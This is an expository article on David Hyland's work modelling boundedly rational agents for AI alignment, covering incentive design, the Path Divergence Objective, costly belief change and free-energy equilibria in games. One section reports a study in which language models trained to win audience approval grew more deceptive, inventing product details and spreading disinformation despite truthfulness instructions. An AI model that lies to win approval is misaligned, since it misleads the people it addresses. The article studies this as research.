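# David Hyland on active inference and models of agency for AI alignment

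## Who David Hyland is, and why he models limited agents

David Hyland is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who studies how agents with limited reasoning ability make decisions, and how others can influence them. He uses "agent" to mean any system that one can usefully describe as acting on its surroundings to achieve goals, such as a person, a firm or a program that trades shares. His research draws on game theory, economics and cognitive science, and bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

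According to his University of Oxford staff page (*David Hyland*), Hyland benchmarked a blockchain protocol and simulated immune cells as a student at the University of Sydney. He spent his honours year on a variant of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward) that also rewards the program for keeping its behaviour varied. He then took a doctorate at Oxford under Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez, and now holds a postdoctoral post on the Large Agent Collider project. The project's group combines machine learning with agent-based modelling, in which researchers simulate many individual actors and observe their collective behaviour.

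In his doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Hyland asks how to harness self-interest for desirable ends. He assumes in the first half that agents reason perfectly, and drops that assumption in the second. Most of the technical chapters began as joint papers.

### Perfect reasoners and a polluted river

The idealised agent of economics is an expected-utility maximiser. It gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights each number by the probability of that outcome, and picks the option with the highest total:

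EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an option and the sum runs over the outcomes *o*. An agent that values money at face value prefers a 30 per cent chance of £100 to a certain £25, since 0.3 × £100 is £30. The agent needs no time or effort to think, however many options there are.

When several such agents interact, the best choice for each depends on what the others choose. The usual prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a chapter based on work with Mittelmann, Murano, Perelli and Wooldridge, Hyland gives the example of two factories that share a river with a village downstream. In each round, a factory either treats its waste water, for a payoff of 0.2, or discharges it untreated, for a payoff of 0.4. The river gets one step dirtier if both discharge, gets one step cleaner if both treat, and stays the same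 if only one discharges. Past a certain threshold, the damage is permanent. Both factories discharging every round is a Nash equilibrium, even though it ruins the river, because either factory would halve its own payoff if it alone switched to treatment.

### The argument from incentives

Hyland's case for studying limited agents starts from the fact that nobody can control every member of a society made up of people and AI systems. He argues that, short of rewiring brains and seizing the source code of every deployed program, the main way to influence such a society is through incentives. He defines these broadly as whatever motivates an agent to act in a particular way. Pay, reputation and a sense of purpose are all incentives in this sense.

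Training gives AI developers some control over their own models, but much of that training works by reward, and Hyland treats choosing a reward as itself a problem of incentive design. Developers also don't control other companies' models or their customers, so when a model negotiates with either, its developer can't set the terms alone.

Whoever designs an incentive needs a model of the agents it is meant to influence, because its effect depends on how they respond. A tax on dirty water, for example, cleans the river only if the factories react as the regulator expected, and each factory's reaction depends on the other's. If perfect rationality were an adequate model, it would be possible to build what Hyland calls an "incentive compiler", software that takes a description of a system and a goal and returns a scheme of incentives with a proof that it works.

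He finds the prospect enticing but lists three obstacles. Nobody can yet describe the real world and human nature adequately as input to a program. Even with such a description, running the program for any large system would take too much computation. And someone would still have to decide which outcomes are desirable and state them precisely enough for a machine, a problem alignment researchers call outer alignment.

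### What it costs to compute an incentive

Hyland and his co-authors can prove the claim about cost, at least for their own models. In the river example, suppose a regulator can tax the two factories. A fixed tax on one would keep the water from getting worse, but that factory could fairly complain. A fixed tax on both would sacrifice more profit than necessary. A tax that alternates between them, depending on the history of play, avoids both problems. The regulator can use a computer to check whether a given tax scheme achieves the goal in some equilibrium or in all of them (verification), and whether any scheme would do so (synthesis).

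Verification is 2EXPTIME-complete for both fixed and history-dependent schemes. A problem is in 2EXPTIME if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the input (strictly, a polynomial in that size). That is 256 steps at n = 3 and about eighteen billion billion at n = 6. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst cases. Synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, except when the goal is a history-dependent scheme that works in *every* equilibrium. The team's best method for that case takes triply exponential time, and Hyland conjectures that nothing faster exists.

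He notes that for verification, the doubly exponential growth comes only from the length of the logical formulae that express the goals, which are short in most applications. "The river is always clean", for example, takes a few symbols. For synthesis, the computation also grows exponentially with how finely the designer wants to adjust the tax, but using coarse steps limits this growth. The team let agents have any goal expressible in a rich logic of time, and Hyland's survey of earlier work lists restricted goal languages for which checking equilibria takes much less computation.

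The results are therefore a serious problem for a general-purpose incentive compiler, but a minor one for a regulator with two factories and one rule. They also concern the difficulty of the designer's task and leave open how the agents decide. If a computer cannot work out the equilibrium, the players are probably not working it out either, which suggests that the results bear on the agents too. However, players can sometimes reach an equilibrium by trial and error without calculating anything.

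### Language models competing for an audience

Hyland also supports his case with an experiment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personas, then commented on the messages and chose between them.

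El and Zou trained models on those choices in two ways. First, they trained the model on whichever message the majority preferred. In the second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages.

Text feedback made both models more persuasive. Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of sales contests, 54.9% of election contests and 52.4% of social media contests. Qwen's win rates were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. The share of harmful messages changed as follows.

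| Harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

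Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product listing did not mention the material. El and Zou checked only one case with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

The percentages in the study's abstract sound more alarming than the figures in the table because they are relative increases, often from a low base. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose 188.6 per cent, from under 2 posts in a hundred to just under 5. Its misrepresentation rose 40 per cent, which is about four extra pitches in a thousand. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

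For Hyland, the experiment illustrates what happens when the incentives of models differ from those of the people they deal with. It does that well, because rewarding the models for winning made them lie more, though nobody had asked them to lie. The two irregular results in the table arguably help his case more. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became more accurate and won more readers. Neither result fits the assumption that a model lies in proportion to what it gains by lying. However, El and Zou did not test any theory of limited reasoning, so their study shows a need for better models of how agents respond but does not favour Hyland's.

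### Which rationality?

Whether real agents fall short of rationality depends on what the word means, and Hyland borrows his distinctions from two critics of the economists' ideal. One of them, Herbert Simon, who originated the idea of bounded rationality, separated normative accounts of how agents should behave to reach their goals from descriptive accounts of how they do behave. He also distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals, whatever produced it, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A driver who tosses a coin and happens to pick the fastest road does well by the substantive standard and badly by the procedural one. Of the two, only the procedural standard lets a theorist account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

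Hyland takes a contrast between axiomatic and ecological rationality from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. An agent is axiomatically rational if its choices obey fixed axioms, such as those from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. Gigerenzer conjectures that this standard holds only in "small worlds", where the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence. Outside small worlds, he argues, one must judge behaviour by how well it fits its setting, and a quick rule of thumb may be rational.

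Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of information, time and computation. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate it with two chess programs in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a paper that argues for building AI from several limited components. One program looks up the move that has worked best for it in each position it has stored, and the other searches ahead from the current position. More memory helps the first program but more thinking time does not, while the second does benefit from more thinking time. Neither plays perfectly, and someone who wanted to predict or improve them would need to know how each falls short. The paper also describes satisficing, Simon's best-known answer to such limits, in which an agent accepts the first option that is good enough instead of continuing to look for the best.

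Limited agents matter to alignment because both people and AI systems are limited. An AI system that infers people's preferences from their choices will get those preferences wrong if it treats every hurried or habitual choice as a considered one. AI systems are themselves limited in how much they can consider at once and how long they can compute. Hyland and colleagues complain that researchers have worked hard to remove these limits but have done little to study how they affect our ability to interpret and steer the systems. Partly for this reason, *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak, Da Costa and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of games between limited agents.

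### The materials for a model of a limited agent

A theory that charges agents for thinking needs a unit of cost. Hyland uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The penalty for departing from a habit can be measured in bits. If a commuter has always split her journeys evenly between two roads and now resolves to take only the second, the penalty is log₂ 2, or one bit. If she had taken the second road only one day in a hundred, it would be log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Keeping to the habit carries no penalty. The Path Divergence Objective, the model of decision-making at the centre of the second half of the thesis, weighs this kind of penalty against expected utility.

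The rest of the framework comes from theoretical neuroscience. According to the free-energy principle, any system that keeps a boundary with its surroundings can be described as doing approximate Bayesian inference, that is, as revising its beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes. This boundary, called a Markov blanket, consists of the states through which the system and its environment affect each other. These are sensory states, which the environment influences but which do not influence it, and active states, which influence the environment but are not directly influenced by it. Only the behaviour of a given animal or program can settle whether it decides in the way this description suggests.

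Active inference turns the description into a method for building and modelling agents. Such an agent has a world model, which consists of its probabilistic beliefs about its surroundings and its own actions. It uses both perception and action to reduce surprise, which is how improbable its sensations are according to that model. For example, someone who expects a warm room but feels a draught can revise her belief about the room or shut the window. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the agent minimises variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. This one aim leads the agent both to seek information and to pursue goals, whereas many other models need a separate motive for curiosity. Hyland's own version divides the agent's internal states into beliefs and preferences, which can influence each other.

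## How a limited agent decides and changes its mind

In *Path Divergence Objective* (2024), Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues combined an agent's beliefs, preferences and habits into one quantity for the agent to minimise, the Path Divergence Objective (PDO). In his thesis, Hyland develops the PDO for decisions and then adapts it to changes of belief.

### From utility to the PDO

The agent thinks in terms of histories. A history *h* is everything that happens up to some final step: the states of the world, which the agent cannot see directly, its observations and its actions. The agent's world model Q gives each history a probability. It includes the agent's policy π, the rule by which it picks actions in the light of what it has observed. Before doing any thinking, the agent has a default model Q₀, which contains its habits, or prior policy π₀. It then looks for the Q that maximises

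E[U(h)] − (1/β) × D(Q ‖ Q₀)

E[U(h)] is the expected utility under Q, and D is the KL divergence from the default. Each unit of divergence offsets 1/β units of expected utility, where β is the rationality parameter, so when β is high, a small gain in utility is enough to justify breaking a habit.

The next step rewrites utility as a probability distribution, the preference model:

P̃(h) = exp(βU(h)) / Z

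Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The better a history, the more probable it is under P̃. Solving for utility gives U(h) = (1/β)(log P̃(h) + log Z). If one substitutes this into the first formula, multiplies by β, drops the constant and reverses the sign, the agent's task is to minimise

G = D(Q ‖ P̃) − E[log Q₀(h)]

This is the PDO. Its first term measures how far the futures the agent expects are from those it would like. The second term grows when the agent plans on histories that are improbable under its default model. The algebra does not change which policy is best, so any motive that appears in the second form must already be present in the first form.

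### One choice between habit and reward

Suppose the agent makes a single choice and knows the value u(a) of each action. Its best policy is then

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(βu(a)) / Z

with Z again making the probabilities add up to one. If habit gives probability 0.9 to an action worth 0 and 0.1 to an action worth 1, then at β = 1 the two weights are 0.9 and 0.27, and the agent picks the better action with probability 0.23. At β = 4 the second weight rises to 5.46 and the probability to 0.86.

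The agent stops short of always taking the better action because the last part of the change adds more penalty than reward. At β = 4, always taking the better action gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of (log 10)/4, or 0.58, which leaves 0.42. Taking it 86 per cent of the time gives a reward of 0.86 and a penalty of 0.40, which leaves 0.46.

The formula makes β hard to measure. Doubling every utility has the same effect on choices as doubling β, so a researcher cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent cares more about the outcome or thinks harder. Habits add another unknown. Ortega and Lee (2014) point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. The PDO is therefore testable only when a researcher has measured the agent's habits and stakes separately.

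The KL divergence also has a defect as a penalty for departing from habit. If habit gives an action zero probability, the penalty for choosing it is infinite, and the agent will never take it however good it is. Hyland avoids this by assuming that the default model gives every history a nonzero probability. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025) met the same problem in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* and had to assign a low probability to the excluded actions. They propose replacing the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far probability has to move. With this measure, a driver used to 50 km/h incurs a smaller penalty for driving at 51 than at 90, whereas the KL divergence does not depend on how close the new speed is to the old one.

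### Does the PDO explain curiosity?

Gavenčiak and colleagues list curiosity among the behaviours that the PDO captures. The argument for this in the thesis splits the first term, D(Q ‖ P̃), into three parts:

− epistemic value + pragmatic value + intention–behaviour gap

Epistemic value is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about hidden states. Despite its name, pragmatic value is a penalty that measures how far the observations the agent expects are from those it prefers. The intention–behaviour gap compares the actions the agent expects to take with those it would like to take. For example, someone may want to run every morning but know that she won't. Epistemic value has a minus sign, so learning lowers the total, which seems to give the agent a motive for curiosity.

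The split holds only if, given the same observations and actions, the preference model assigns the same probabilities to hidden states as the agent's beliefs do. Hyland interprets this condition as meaning that the agent has preferences only about what crosses its Markov blanket, but such preferences aren't enough to meet it. If utility depends only on observations and actions, then exp(βU) is the same for every hidden state, and the preference model treats all of them as equally probable, however sure the agent is of the true one. To meet the condition, the utility of a history must contain an extra term, (1/β) log Q(s | o, a), where *s*, *o* and *a* are its states, observations and actions. On average, that term rewards the agent for being certain. The split therefore only reveals a preference for knowledge that was already assumed in the agent's utility.

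The PDO's second term matters too. Hyland mostly studies agents whose world model is fixed, so that only the policy can change. Q and Q₀ then agree about how states and observations arise, and those probabilities cancel between the two terms. What remains is

G = expected cost of departing from π₀ − E[log P̃(h)]

E[log P̃(h)] equals β times expected utility plus a constant, so no separate term for information remains. The agent therefore has reason to spend resources on information only if it will improve later choices, or if the utility function already rewards knowing things.

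*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) distinguishes two general types of agent. The first tries to match its expected futures to its preferred ones, which gives it a built-in drive to gain information. The second maximises reward minus a cost on its actions and has no such built-in drive. The PDO resembles the first type when written as a divergence, but with a fixed world model it belongs to the second.

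Expected utility theory already explains why an agent would seek useful information. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) discusses a maze in which one arm holds a reward of 1, the other a punishment of −1, and a cue shows which is which. Some proponents of active inference had claimed that an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent to the cue. Kuhn replies that the maximiser would read it, because gambling on an arm is worth 0 on average and reading the cue first is worth 1. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) argues that a bonus for information can distract an agent from the reward.

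People seem to want some information for its own sake. *When knowledge hurts* reports an experiment in which participants could accept pain to learn early how a coin-flip lottery had turned out, though they could do nothing with the answer. They accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* cites similar studies in which people gave up money or made a physical effort. The size of the expected winnings and the gap between the two prizes also predicted whether participants in the pain experiment asked to know, although neither made the answer more useful. A low β therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, even though an agent that chose at random would also accept half the time. To reproduce this behaviour with a fixed world model, a modeller would have to include the wish to know in the utility function.

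### The maze simulation

Hyland and his co-authors compared the PDO with other models in a similar maze. One arm holds a reward of +1 and another a punishment of −4. A third arm holds a cue that shows which is which, but reading it carries a penalty, which the team varied. The agent has two moves. Entering one of the first two arms at random yields −1.5 on average, staying put yields 0, and reading the cue and then collecting the reward yields 1 minus the penalty. The best policy is therefore to read the cue if the penalty is less than 1 and otherwise to stay put.

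| Model | What it does |
|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | Follows the best policy throughout |
| Expected free energy | Stops reading the cue once its cost exceeds the value the model puts on the information |
| Sophisticated expected free energy | Still reads the cue at costs between 1 and 1.5; above that, enters an arm at random and corrects itself, averaging −0.5 |
| PDO | Changes smoothly with the cost and approaches the best policy as β rises |

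Expected free energy, the usual objective in active inference, adds a bonus for information to the value of preferred observations. An agent using the sophisticated version also plans for how its beliefs will change along the way. This agent overvalues the cue, and Wei's analysis suggests that this is because it counts the same information twice, once in planning to use what it learns and again in the bonus for learning it.

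The PDO agent makes mistakes for a different reason, which is that it doesn't fully overcome its habits. Suppose it habitually chooses among the four locations at random, and reading the cue carries a penalty of 1.2. Applying the one-step formula backwards from the second move shows that the agent mistakenly reads the cue first on about 26 per cent of runs at β = 4, and on about 4 per cent at β = 16. The error keeps shrinking as β rises.

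The team also measured how much control a policy requires. With four locations to choose from on each move, a fully determined plan differs from random movement by 4 bits. When the penalty for reading the cue is exactly 1, staying put and reading the cue are equally good, so the agent can choose between them at random and needs only 3 bits of control.

The simulation makes the differences between the models easy to see, but it has only two moves and uses no data from people or animals, so it cannot show which model describes real behaviour.

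### What happens to expected utility

The PDO keeps the utility function and the weighting by probability, and it recovers expected-utility maximisation as β grows without limit. Hyland therefore amends expected-utility theory rather than rejecting it, adding a penalty for departing from habit.

Other critics reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms themselves. There are four:

- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
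- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Someone who denies completeness might say that neither a career in law nor a career in music is better than the other, and that they aren't equally good either. The PDO doesn't allow for this view, because it gives every history a number. It also doesn't answer Gigerenzer's complaint about small worlds, because the agent needs a probability and a utility for every possible history before it starts.

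The agent does depart from the independence axiom in one respect. Under expected utility, a random mix of two actions is never worth more than the better action alone, but in the example above the mix was worth 0.46 and the better action 0.42. A defender of the axioms can reply that the agent still ranks *outcomes* by expected utility, and that the penalty applies only to how it chooses among them.

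One advantage of keeping a utility function is that it can represent caution about risk. Kuhn imagines a paraglider who can try for a 1 km peak with a 60 per cent chance of success or a 1.5 km peak with a 40 per cent chance. The active-inference agent in this example is indifferent, since both options average 0.6 km. An expected-utility maximiser can prefer the safer peak if each extra metre matters less to it than the last. The PDO can represent that caution too, because Hyland allows any utility function over histories.

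### Exact optimisation by an agent that cannot optimise

The team's algorithm finds the policy that minimises the PDO by working backwards. For each sequence of observations the agent might have made, it calculates what could follow each action and then applies the one-step formula. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so with ten possible observations at each step, there are a million sequences of length six. Hyland notes that no algorithm can avoid this growth if it has to write out what to do after every sequence.

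It seems odd to use a harder optimisation problem to model an agent that is too limited to optimise. Ortega and Lee answer this objection for the family of models that includes the PDO. On their account, the agent tries to maximise utility and runs out of resources, without weighing the resources that thinking uses. To an outside observer, the result looks like an optimal compromise.

They add that an agent can draw a choice from the right distribution without evaluating every option. In one such procedure, the agent thinks of actions as often as habit suggests them. It accepts each with probability exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much worse the action is than the best available, and otherwise tries again. In the example with two actions, this takes an average of 2.3 attempts at β = 1 and 8.6 at β = 4, so β can naturally be read as persistence. *Bounded rational decision-making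 from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) supports a similar reading, in which an agent improves its choice step by step and can stop at any time.

These replies are convincing for a single choice, provided the agent can tell how good the best option is. Over many steps, it also has to know where each action leads. Hyland assumes that the agent gets this knowledge through exact Bayesian inference, and he acknowledges that the PDO leaves out the effort of learning a world model and inferring hidden states. The PDO measures the effort it does include by the result of thinking rather than the work involved, so a chess player who thinks for an hour and then makes her usual move is counted as having made no effort.

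Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish models of what an agent does while reasoning from "as if" models, which only describe the resulting behaviour. The PDO is easier to defend as an "as if" model. Anyone who wants to predict the agent then has to do the exponential computation, which is much the same obstacle as with the incentive compiler. Hyland hopes to reduce this computation with approximate methods that explore only part of the tree of possibilities.

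### The price of changing one's mind

If the agent could revise its beliefs under the same trade-off, it would shift probability towards the futures it likes. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, turn this wishful thinking into a model of human belief. A person with prior belief *p* who receives evidence *o* adopts the new belief *q* that maximises

A(q) + α × E[log p(o | s)] − λ × D(q ‖ p)

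A(q) is the comfort or social benefit of holding the belief, α is the weight the person gives to explaining the evidence, and λ is her resistance to change. If each possible state *s* has a fixed value c(s) to someone who believes in it, the solution is

q(s) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)^(α/λ) × exp(c(s)/λ)

With no such values and α = λ, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a founder gives her company a 30 per cent chance of success and then hears news that is twice as likely if the company is going to fail. Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 18 per cent. If believing in success is worth 1 to her and α = λ = 1, she ends at 37 per cent, more confident than before the news. If λ is 4 instead, she ends at 32 per cent, close to her original estimate.

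Hyland and Albarracin ran three simulations with beliefs about a two-valued state, such as the result of a coin toss. The first confirmed that a high λ keeps beliefs near the prior and a high α makes them follow the evidence closely. In the second, an agent chose between evidence for the belief it wanted, which would require a large revision of its beliefs, and evidence against it, which would require a small one. It chose the welcome evidence when λ was below a threshold and the unwelcome evidence when λ was above it. When the welcome evidence also required the smaller revision, the agent always chose it.

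They call this a form of confirmation bias, but the agent favours what it wishes to believe, while the term usually refers to favouring what one already believes. The agent also chooses between the two pieces of evidence by comparing the beliefs each would produce, so it has to know what they contain before choosing. The pattern has other possible causes, since *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) derives confirmatory patterns of belief from a decision-maker who follows standard Bayesian inference.

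In the third simulation, two agents with the same prior saw the same evidence but wanted opposite conclusions. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ or α was low and converged as these rose. This is a weak result because the disagreement comes directly from their opposed wishes. If each agent values its preferred belief at 1, the solution above implies that their log-odds differ by exactly 2/λ whatever evidence they see, even if they see none.

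Hyland and Albarracin argue that such biases are adaptive responses to real costs and not simply flaws, but no simulation tests whether biased agents fare better than unbiased ones. A study they cite complicates the argument, because it found that American partisans greatly overestimated the backlash they would face from their own side for dissenting. Someone who keeps a belief for fear of that backlash may be responding to a largely imaginary cost. Hyland and Albarracin describe their results as qualitative and call for laboratory and field experiments.

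They also recommend changing minds in small steps, which lowers the total KL divergence. Moving from 30 to 70 per cent confidence gives a divergence of 0.34 in one jump, but only 0.17 in total with a stop at 50 per cent. More stops bring the total close to zero, so an agent that updates often enough barely resists change. The influence of wishes also builds up with each update. With λ = 1, the founder still moves from 30 to 54 per cent after hearing a remark irrelevant to her company, and enough such remarks would make her certain of success. Hyland and Albarracin acknowledge that their model does not yet include time. Without it, λ does not determine how stubborn someone will be over a week of small updates.

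## Games between limited agents

Unlike the maze and the piece of news in the earlier examples, other agents react to what an agent does. *Free-Energy Equilibria*, a workshop paper by Hyland, Gavenčiak, Da Costa, Heins, Kovařík, Gutierrez, Wooldridge and Kulveit, extends the PDO to interactions between agents, and Hyland gives a fuller version in his thesis. Researchers in active inference have modelled many kinds of interaction between limited agents, but Hyland thinks they still lack a general theory of such interactions.

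Ortega and Lee had already shown that a single agent who trades utility against departures from habit behaves as if it faced an imaginary adversary, whereas the opponents in the newer theory are real and have their own aims. The imaginary adversary can lower the payoff of any option but incurs an exponential penalty for doing so. It does best by making all the agent's options equally good, which is also a feature of Nash equilibria in which players choose at random.

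### Equilibrium with private information

In another version of the river example, neither of the two factories can see how dirty the water is. At each step, each factory gets its own unreliable reading, and then both decide at the same time whether to treat their waste. The river's next state depends on its current state, both decisions and chance. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, and each factory's utility depends on the whole history. Game theorists call this a partially observable stochastic game.

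Each factory's world model contains beliefs about the river's starting state, how readings depend on that state, how the river responds to waste, and what the other factory will do. It also contains the factory's own policy, which the factory knows. Each agent *i* has its own habits, utility function and rationality parameter βᵢ, and so its own PDO, Gᵢ. A set of policies is an independent free-energy equilibrium if, for every agent and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

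Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Gᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. No agent can lower its own PDO by changing only its own policy.

Agents can also coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with traffic lights. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random device picks a joint plan, and no player would gain by opting out before learning what the device has picked. In the free-energy version, no player would lower its PDO by opting out at that point.

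This change penalizes coordination. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and a crash gives both −10. A light that lets each driver through half the time gives each an average of 0.5, so perfect reasoners obey it. Now suppose the drivers habitually go or wait at random, independently of each other. If they obey the light, each still goes half the time, but their choices are always opposite, which is a one-bit departure from habit by Hyland's definition. When β is below about 0.36, a driver has a lower PDO if she ignores the light and mostly waits.

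### Habit in the prisoner's dilemma

In a one-shot game, each player chooses a single action and all choose at once. Hyland proves that policies in such a game form an independent free-energy equilibrium exactly when every player's policy satisfies

πᵢ(a) = πᵢ⁰(a) × exp(βᵢuᵢ(a)) / Z

This is the formula for a single choice between habit and reward, except that uᵢ(a) is now the expected utility of action *a* given the other players' policies. Each policy depends on the others, so one has to solve for them all together. If habit favours no action, the result is the logit quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Its players choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. Hyland's version also weights their choices by habit.

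The prisoner's dilemma shows what the weighting does. Each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. When the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so defecting is better by 1 + q. If both players have the same β and the same habitual probability of cooperating, p₀, they cooperate in equilibrium with a probability *p* that solves

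p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(β(1 + p)))

For p₀ = 0.5 and β = 1, the solution is about 0.23. Substituting 0.23 into the right-hand side gives 1/(1 + 3.42), which is also about 0.23.

| β | Cooperation when p₀ = 0.5 | Cooperation when p₀ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

As β grows, both columns fall towards 0, the Nash equilibrium, where the players are worse off. At β = 1, the habitual cooperators average 2.5 points each and the players without a habit average 1.6, while perfect reasoners get 1. Each habitual cooperator benefits from the other's habit, though she would score more if she alone dropped hers.

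The workshop paper proposes studying cooperation by comparing free-energy equilibria with joint free-energy minimisation, in which the agents choose their policies together. If the two players without a habit minimised the sum of their PDOs at β = 1, each would cooperate with probability 0.80 instead of 0.23. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) similarly found, in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, that their agents' choices did not always minimise expected free energy for the group.

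### Preferences about other agents

When Hyland splits the PDO into parts for several agents, he gets one new part, which he calls social preferences. It measures how far an agent's predictions about the other agents' observations and actions are from what it would like those observations and actions to be. He connects it with empathy and with inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes.

The new term need not involve goodwill. Even a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma has strong preferences about the other player's behaviour, because she earns more if the other cooperates. At β = 1, her preference model assigns probability 0.98 to the other cooperating when she defects. As in the single-agent case, the split adds no motive that wasn't already in the utility function.

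A modeller who wants agents to care about each other therefore has to include that in their utility. If each player values the other's payoff half as much as her own, the cooperation rate rises from 0.23 to 0.55 at β = 1 with no habit for or against cooperating. A habit of cooperating can raise the rate by as much, but its effect disappears as β grows, whereas the rate for players who care about each other and follow the same policy approaches two thirds.

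### What the theorems establish

Hyland's main theorem is that, as every agent's β grows without limit, any policies that the correlated free-energy equilibria approach are a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game, and any that the independent ones approach are a Nash equilibrium. The standard theory is therefore a limiting case of Hyland's.

The converse does not hold. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But A is never worse than B, and it is better whenever the other player might pick A. Limited agents whose habits give A a nonzero probability will move towards A as β grows, so they never approach the equilibrium at B.

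Hyland proves that a free-energy equilibrium always exists in one-shot games. He leaves the question open for games with several steps and private observations, partly because he takes the space of policies to be infinite-dimensional. However, he also assumes a finite number of steps, observations and actions, which makes a policy a finite list of probabilities. If each policy is described by the probabilities it gives to whole sequences of the agent's own actions, expected utility is linear in those probabilities and the KL penalty is convex. A standard existence theorem for games then seems to show that an equilibrium exists for independent policies.

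Finding an equilibrium is harder. An obvious method is to let each agent repeatedly adjust its policy to the others' current policies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the policies settle within a few rounds. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both players start without a habit and adjust at the same time, they settle on choosing at random when β is below 1 but cycle when it is above 1, so more rational players can be further from equilibrium. Hyland acknowledges that learning in games can produce cycles or even chaos, and that there are few guarantees of convergence for games with several steps.

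### Agents who are wrong about the game

The theorem about growing β assumes that every agent knows the rules of the game, everyone's utility function and the other agents' policies. It also assumes that beliefs stay fixed while policies change. These assumptions exclude much of what motivated the theory, since the workshop paper lists "biased or incorrect world models" among the things the theory can represent.

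The link to Nash equilibrium depends on accurate beliefs. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma wrongly believe that a referee will fine anyone who defects 3 points. If neither has a habit of cooperating or defecting, each cooperates with probability 0.77 at β = 1, and this probability approaches 1 as β grows. A higher β makes them more likely to choose the best action in the game they imagine, which moves them further from the equilibrium of the actual game. As they defect less often, they also have fewer chances to discover that there is no referee.

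Hyland replies that he chose the assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable and the parallel with classical game theory clear. The framework, he says, does not require agents to have accurate models or perform exact inference. He also argues that equilibria are useful for studying systems that never reach them, because they show where behaviour might settle. This is a reasonable defence of the definitions, which apply unchanged to the players with the imaginary referee. But the theory still has no theorem about agents who are mistaken or still learning.

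That gap matters when one asks what the framework adds to quantal response equilibrium. In a one-shot game with known rules, it adds only habit, which is hard to distinguish from a preference. At β = 1, a habit of cooperating nine times in ten has the same effect as a bonus of log 9, or about 2.2 points, for cooperating. An experimenter could separate the two by making players decide quickly, if haste lowers β. Habitual cooperators would then move towards cooperating 90 per cent of the time, while players who simply like cooperating would move towards 50 per cent.

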